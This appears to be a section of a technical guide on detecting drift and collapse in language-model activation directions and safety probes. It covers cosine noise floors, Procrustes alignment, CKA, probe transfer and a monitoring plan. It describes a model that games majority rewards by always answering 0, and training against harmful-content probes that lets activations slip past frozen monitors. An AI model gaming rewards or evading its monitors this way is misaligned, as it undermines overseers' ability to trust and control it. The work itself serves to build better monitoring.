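An evaluation is circular when it measures success by the same quantity that training optimises. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), for example, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority rewards, which reward an answer for matching the model's most common answer to that question. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question. Asked for the mass of sugar in a solution, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams in its reasoning and then answered 0. It received the full reward of 1.0 because all of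 its answers agreed.

A simple way to find this fault is to work out what score a useless model would get. A model that always answers 0 is perfectly consistent. A network with constant activations can predict them without error. In contrast-consistent search, a probe that detects the word "Banana" can reach almost zero loss. These scores alone are not evidence of success. The adversary's score in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments was misleading for a related reason, since the network was trained to lower it.

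Evaluation can also be partly circular, as in *Features as Rewards*, where Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and the final grades. Zuo and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their models against official answers that were not used in training.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues had to rule out a similar possibility, because a model can predict its own behaviour perfectly by never changing its answer and always predicting no change. They checked that the trained model's behaviour was still about as varied as the original model's, and that the trained model predicted both changed and unchanged answers well. They also trained a second model to explain the first one's behaviour. The second model was right 78.5% of the time and the first was right 88% of the time, so the first model's behaviour had not simply become easier to predict.

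## How can drift and collapse be detected?

Developers who recompute a direction usually check for drift by measuring its cosine similarity to the old one, as Du and colleagues did during fine-tuning. A low similarity may mean that the direction no longer represents the same concept. A low similarity can also result from computing the direction with too few prompts, or from a rotation of the whole activation space that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

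### The noise floor of a cosine

Suppose a researcher measures the refusal direction of an unchanged model twice, each time with $n$ new harmful prompts and $n$ new harmless ones. The true difference between the two classes' mean activations is a vector $r$ of length $\delta$. Activations vary around their class mean with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions.

Averaging over $n$ prompts divides the variance by $n$, and subtracting one average from the other adds their variances. Each measured direction is therefore $r$ plus a random error with variance $2\sigma^2/n$ in every dimension. The errors in the two measurements are independent, so on average they add nothing to the dot product. But each error makes its own direction longer:

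$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r_1 \cdot \hat r_2] = \delta^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\hat r_1\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\hat r_2\|^2 = \delta^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

Dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths gives, approximately,

$$\cos(\hat r_1, \hat r_2) \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 2\sigma^2 d/n}$$

With $d = 4096$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 16$, the cosine is 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) at 32 prompts per class and about 0.94 at 500, even though this example has no drift.

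Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives the same kind of formula for two halves of one sample, and the formula matched simulations to within 0.0015. Real refusal directions can be much easier to measure than the one in the example. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the harmful and harmless averages were 0.84 to 1.56 standard deviations apart per dimension, depending on the layer, compared with 0.25 in the example. Directions computed from two halves of a sample with 256 prompts per class had a cosine similarity of 0.978 to 0.994. With the same separation, the 32 prompts per class that Yu and colleagues use would give a floor of roughly 0.92 to 0.98, so a cosine of 0.7 would mean that the direction had really moved. A concept that separates the activations less clearly would have a lower floor.

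A high cosine is also hard to interpret without the floor. An earlier study reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of Llama 2 7B and a compressed copy, but did not give the number of prompts. Varshney estimates that directions computed from two halves of a sample from an unchanged model would have a cosine of 0.958 to 0.984 with 100 prompts per class, and 0.992 to 0.997 with 512.

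The formula assumes equal noise and equal separation in both measurements, and training can change either. If $\sigma$ doubles in the new model while $r$ stays the same, the expected cosine at 500 prompts falls from 0.94 to 0.87.

The remedy is to measure the noise in each model separately, by splitting its prompts into two random halves, computing a direction from each half and taking the cosine between them. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, use these split-half cosines to correct a comparison between two models:

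$$\text{corrected cosine} = \frac{\cos(\text{old}, \text{new})}{\sqrt{\cos(\text{old half 1}, \text{old half 2})\;\cos(\text{new half 1}, \text{new half 2})}}$$

The old and new directions in the numerator come from different halves of the prompts, so they share no sampling errors. If the halves agree at 0.4 in the old model and 0.9 in the new one, the correction raises an observed cosine of 0.3 to 0.5. The correction is unreliable when the halves barely agree, which is a reason to track a difference of means rather than the weights of a trained probe. In Alpman and Altun's experiments, the halves agreed at 0.78 to 0.97 for differences of means, but only at 0.07 to 0.18 for classifiers that also adjusted for correlations between dimensions.

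Varshney applied a similar test to simulated compression. With the weights stored in 4 bits, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Within the compressed model, directions computed from random halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits. Because 0.965 is more than two standard deviations below 0.980, Varshney counts the difference as a real rotation. With 8 bits the cosine with the original was 0.9999, but the test could not have detected a drop of less than about 0.01.

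Bootstrapping is an alternative that needs more care. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) redraws 32 training pairs with replacement 200 times, refits a probe each time, and compares it with the probe fitted to all the pairs. It considers the probe stable if the average cosine is above 0.8. But the redrawn samples come from the same pairs used to fit the full-data probe, so they share its errors. In the example with 32 prompts per class, the bootstrap cosine for a difference of means would be about 0.82, although independent measurements have a cosine of only 0.5. It would still be about 0.71 if there were no true difference between the classes.

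### Rotations that change nothing

A rotation larger than the noise can still be harmless. Suppose the next layer multiplies each activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. If training rotates every activation by $Q$ and changes the weights to $WQ^\top$, the result is the same:

$$(WQ^\top)(Qh) = Wh$$

A quarter turn changes the refusal direction from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and the weights applied to it from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The old and new directions have a cosine of zero, but the network's outputs are identical. The outputs can stay the same only where later layers apply weight matrices to the activations. A rotation just before a step that treats each number separately, such as setting negative numbers to zero, would change the output.

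Training rarely produces an exact rotation of this kind, but an old probe can still work after a direction has turned a long way. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* fits probes for unsafe requests to four base models and applies them to chat and reasoning models trained from those bases. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, while the old probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

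The paper also computes 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". In the distilled reasoning models, these directions turned about as much as the safety direction, so most of the movement was not specific to safety. Adding a few control directions to any measurement of drift would take little extra work.

The cosine also depends on how the activations are scaled. On raw activations from one model, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the data, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model made the cosine much steadier.

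Procrustes alignment removes a rotation before comparing directions. It takes the old and new activations on the same unlabelled inputs as tables $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted, and finds the rotation (or reflection) $R$ that brings them closest:

$$\min_R \|XR - Y\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I$$

The cosine between the new direction and the old one, after applying the Procrustes rotation $R$ to the old one, measures change that is not due to a rotation of the whole space. Procrustes alignment therefore does not detect such a rotation, which would break a frozen probe. It also needs many inputs, because 600 sentences determine the rotation in at most 599 dimensions.

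Alpman and Altun used Procrustes alignment to transfer probes between six language models from different developers, a much larger change than a few training steps. On a task built from mathematics problems, the transferred probe had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the new model's own probe, but kept about 95% of its AUROC above chance. This can happen when the classes are far apart. In the earlier example with $\delta = 16$, a probe with a cosine of 0.13 to the true direction still separates the classes by $16 \times 0.13$, or about 2.1 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.93.

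More flexible maps matched the two models' activations on neutral text better than a rotation did, but transferred the probes less accurately. These maps fitted the directions in which activations on ordinary text vary most and shrank weaker directions that the probes needed.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) has a similar weakness. It compares the similarities between inputs within each model, and its linear version is

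$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\;\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

with the averages again subtracted. CKA is 1 if the new activations are a rotated, shifted or uniformly scaled copy of the old ones. But directions with high variance dominate it. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and only the second carries refusal. If training deletes the second coordinate, CKA is still 0.99995. CKA also takes no account of a deployed probe or its threshold, as Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, point out.

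CKA also varies with sample size. In *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026), estimates from smaller samples were further from the estimate based on 5,000 image–text pairs. Every CKA value in a training log should therefore be computed on the same set of inputs.

### Old and new probes on old and new activations

A more direct test is to check whether probes can still read labels from the activations. This involves training one probe on the old activations and another on the new ones, using the same inputs and labels from outside the model. Both probes are then scored on both sets of activations, using held-out labelled inputs. The accuracies in this table are invented to illustrate the main patterns.

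| Old probe, old activations | Old probe, new activations | New probe, old activations | New probe, new activations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 94% | 95% | The old direction still works, whatever the cosine |
| 95% | 60% | 62% | 94% | The information survives, but in a different direction |
| 95% | 60% | 58% | 62% | A linear probe can no longer read it at this layer |
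| 95% | 94% | 70% | 97% | The new probe uses something that became informative during training |
| 95% | 93% | 80% | 80% | The new probe fits badly, so the old one is better |
| 60% | 61% | 60% | 95% | The concept became readable during training |

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran most of this test on two chat models, using probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal. Compressing the weights cut a frozen probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, depending on the kind of compression. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights did so in 43–54% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and refusal probes were the least. Fitting new probes recovered most of the lost AUROC, which matches the second row of the table.

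Other results don't match a single row of the table. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a language model was trained by reinforcement learning on code. The score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss. The other half may be information that was lost, that a linear probe can't read, or that moved to another layer, so the paper doesn't divide the drop between rotation and loss.

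The test can also mislead when the labelled inputs are too easy. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fits truth probes on trials where a model deals with an ally and tests them on trials with a rival, whom it may deceive. For one version of the prompt, a frozen probe and a refitted one both scored 100% on the ally trials, but on the rival trials the frozen probe scored 98.6% and the refitted one 8.0%. In another experiment, the frozen probes fell to 28.2% while refitted ones reached 100%. When truth and another property always occur together in the labelled data, a probe can learn either, so the data should include cases where they differ.

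A third problem is a shift in a probe's scores, which AUROC can miss because it depends only on how the probe ranks inputs. If training raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but more harmless prompts cross a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the share back to about 1% without new labels.

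Setting a new threshold works when all the scores have shifted. In Varshney's constructed examples, it recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of the accuracy lost when the signal became weaker. Plotting the new scores against the old ones for the same inputs shows which change has happened. A shift moves the line up or down, and a weaker signal makes it flatter.

Realigning the activations doesn't guarantee a correct threshold either. Duan found that realignment without labels restored the ranking in every case that needed it. But Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases after a Procrustes alignment. The two-by-two test should therefore record both AUROC and accuracy at the threshold in use.

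### Does the direction still affect behaviour?

A probe may read information that the model doesn't use. The addition and removal tests that Xie and colleagues used to choose a direction can check for this. After training, running the removal test with both the old and the new direction is more informative than testing either alone.

| Removing the old direction | Removing the new direction | Likely explanation |
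|---|---|---|
| Refusals fall | Refusals fall | Both still capture the mechanism |
| Little effect | Refusals fall | The mechanism has moved, so the new direction is better |
| Refusals fall | Little effect | The new measurement is poor, so the old one is better |
| Little effect | Little effect | Refusal uses several directions, or neither measurement captures it |

The last row is informative only if the model still refuses harmful prompts when nothing is removed. Each test also needs a comparison with a random direction of the same length, because a large enough change to the activations will disrupt any model. When Varshney added a refusal vector scaled to the size of the activations, refusals rose almost to their maximum. At four times that strength, refusals fell to zero, possibly because the model no longer wrote coherent text.

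Refusal counts can also be wrong. In a pilot run by Varshney, the model appeared to refuse 37.5% of harmless prompts. But 23 of the 24 flagged answers contained "I'm sorry" because a loading error had left out the passage the model was asked to work on. After the prompts were repaired, the rate was 5%. Someone should read a sample of the answers before concluding that a direction has stopped working.

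Swapping activations between checkpoints can show where a change in behaviour comes from. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this with base and post-trained versions of language models that judge, among other things, a text's authorship. Probes on the text's tokens worked about as well after post-training as before, so those probes alone would have missed the change in judgement. At the final token, where the answer forms, even refitted probes did worse in four of the six model families on at least one set of texts. Replacing one version's activations with the other's at the tokens after the text, from the middle layers onward, transferred the change in judgement.

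A changed direction sometimes accompanies a changed mechanism. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the same base models to refuse: imitation, imitation with written reasoning, and preference training. The refusal directions differed, and the one from training with reasoning was the least like the others. Swapping activations in Llama 3.1 8B showed that refusal also relied on different parts of the network. The largest effect came from an attention head after plain imitation, and from a feed-forward block in the last layer after training with reasoning.

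### Measuring collapse

Chen and He's measure of spread is the simplest check for complete collapse. For vectors of length 1 with $d$ features, a healthy value is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, because the squares of the features average $1/d$ and each feature averages about zero across inputs. With 2,048 features, that is about 0.022.

Measuring spread does not detect partial collapse, however. If half of the images produce the vector $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)/\sqrt{d}$ and the other half produce its negative, every number in the vector has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, even though all the features lie on one line.

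Effective rank detects this. Put the features of many inputs in a table, one row per input. The table's singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how much of its content lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, divide them by their sum and compute

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

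This is the exponential of an entropy, so it is highest when the features use all directions equally.

| Singular values | RankMe | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 2.56 | 1.06 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Stable rank, which Labunets used to count refusal directions, squares the singular values, which gives weaker directions much less weight. The two measures can differ widely on the same features, so a log should use only one. The rank also can't exceed the number of inputs. Garrido and colleagues use 25,600 images, but a table built from 64 answers has a rank of at most 64, however varied the answers are.

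Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 image models trained with five self-supervised methods. Choosing settings by the highest effective rank, which requires no labels, lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average compared with choosing them by labelled accuracy. The gap was larger in some cases. When they chose DINO's teacher temperature by effective rank and tested the projector's outputs, accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet averaged 52.6%, compared with 55.6% when they chose it using ImageNet labels.

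High rank was necessary for good accuracy but not sufficient. With one method, the model that did best at recognising cars did not have the highest rank. A network that output random noise for every image would have nearly the highest possible effective rank, but its features would be useless. Garrido and colleagues advise comparing only runs of the same method, because methods differ in more than their rank. Monitoring fits this advice because it compares checkpoints of one run.

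*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared seven such measures on 260 image models and six datasets. Intrinsic dimension predicted accuracy best. It uses the distances between neighbouring points to estimate how many numbers are needed to describe a position among the features. But every measure's reliability depended on the network's design and training objective. Arputharaj and colleagues expect effective rank to detect collapse reliably but not to capture quality, since it also counts directions that carry no useful information.

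None of these experiments tested how varied a language model's answers were. A model's activations can fill many dimensions even if it solves every problem in the same way, so detecting that kind of collapse requires testing its outputs, for example with pass@16.

### A monitoring plan

The cheapest measurements can run all the time, and the ones that need labels can wait for a refresh.

| When | What to record | What it can reveal |
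|---|---|---|
| Every step | Loss, KL divergence between teacher and student, entropy, average and longest answer, length of any self-computed vector | Sudden changes, repetitive or runaway text |
| Every few hundred steps, on fixed unlabelled inputs | Spread, effective rank, CKA with the starting model | Collapse and large changes in the activations |
| At each refresh of a direction or probe | Split-half cosines, corrected cosines, control directions, two-by-two probe test, addition and removal tests, false-positive rate at the current threshold | Whether the new target still represents the concept |
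| At each refresh of a teacher | Accuracy and pass@16 on labelled questions | Whether the student is good enough to copy |
| At a few planned points | Behaviour on a sealed labelled set | Whether the other measurements can be trusted |

At each refresh, the new direction should be compared with the original as well as the previous one. A direction that turns 5 degrees at every refresh has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with its predecessor. If it keeps turning the same way, it is at a right angle to the original after 18 refreshes.

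If new directions keep failing their tests, the run should stop. Alarm levels have to be based on measurements of the model being trained, for example how much each measure varied during a stretch of training that later proved healthy.

The labelled data should be split into three separate sets. The training loop uses the first to get its directions, probes and any rewards. The second is for deciding whether to accept a refresh. Training never computes a loss on this set, but repeated decisions still select for models that happen to do well on it. The third, sealed set is used for neither training nor refresh decisions. It should contain new kinds of request and cases where the concept and its likely substitutes differ, such as harmless requests that sound dangerous.

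The second and third sets need to be large enough for the rates they measure. If a probe should flag 1% of harmless requests, 1,000 requests give about 10 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a doubling of the rate is usually noticeable. With 100 requests, the expected number is one, so a doubling is too small to notice.

Developers should never use accuracy on the sealed set as a training target, or to pick a checkpoint, tune a setting or decide when to stop, because each of these uses selects for errors in the set. If a result on the sealed set leads to a change in training, the next evaluation needs new examples.

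The other measures also become unreliable once training optimises them. A loss that rewards effective rank can raise it by adding noise to the features, and a reward for long-range agreement between directions can preserve a vector that no longer controls behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains a model against probes for harmful content. Activations crossed a frozen probe's boundary within the first few steps, and continually refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees. In one benign answer from a model trained against a continuously updated probe, a probe fitted from scratch still scored the word "bomb" highest. As with Elazar and Goldberg's adversary, a newly fitted probe is a better check than the one used in training.
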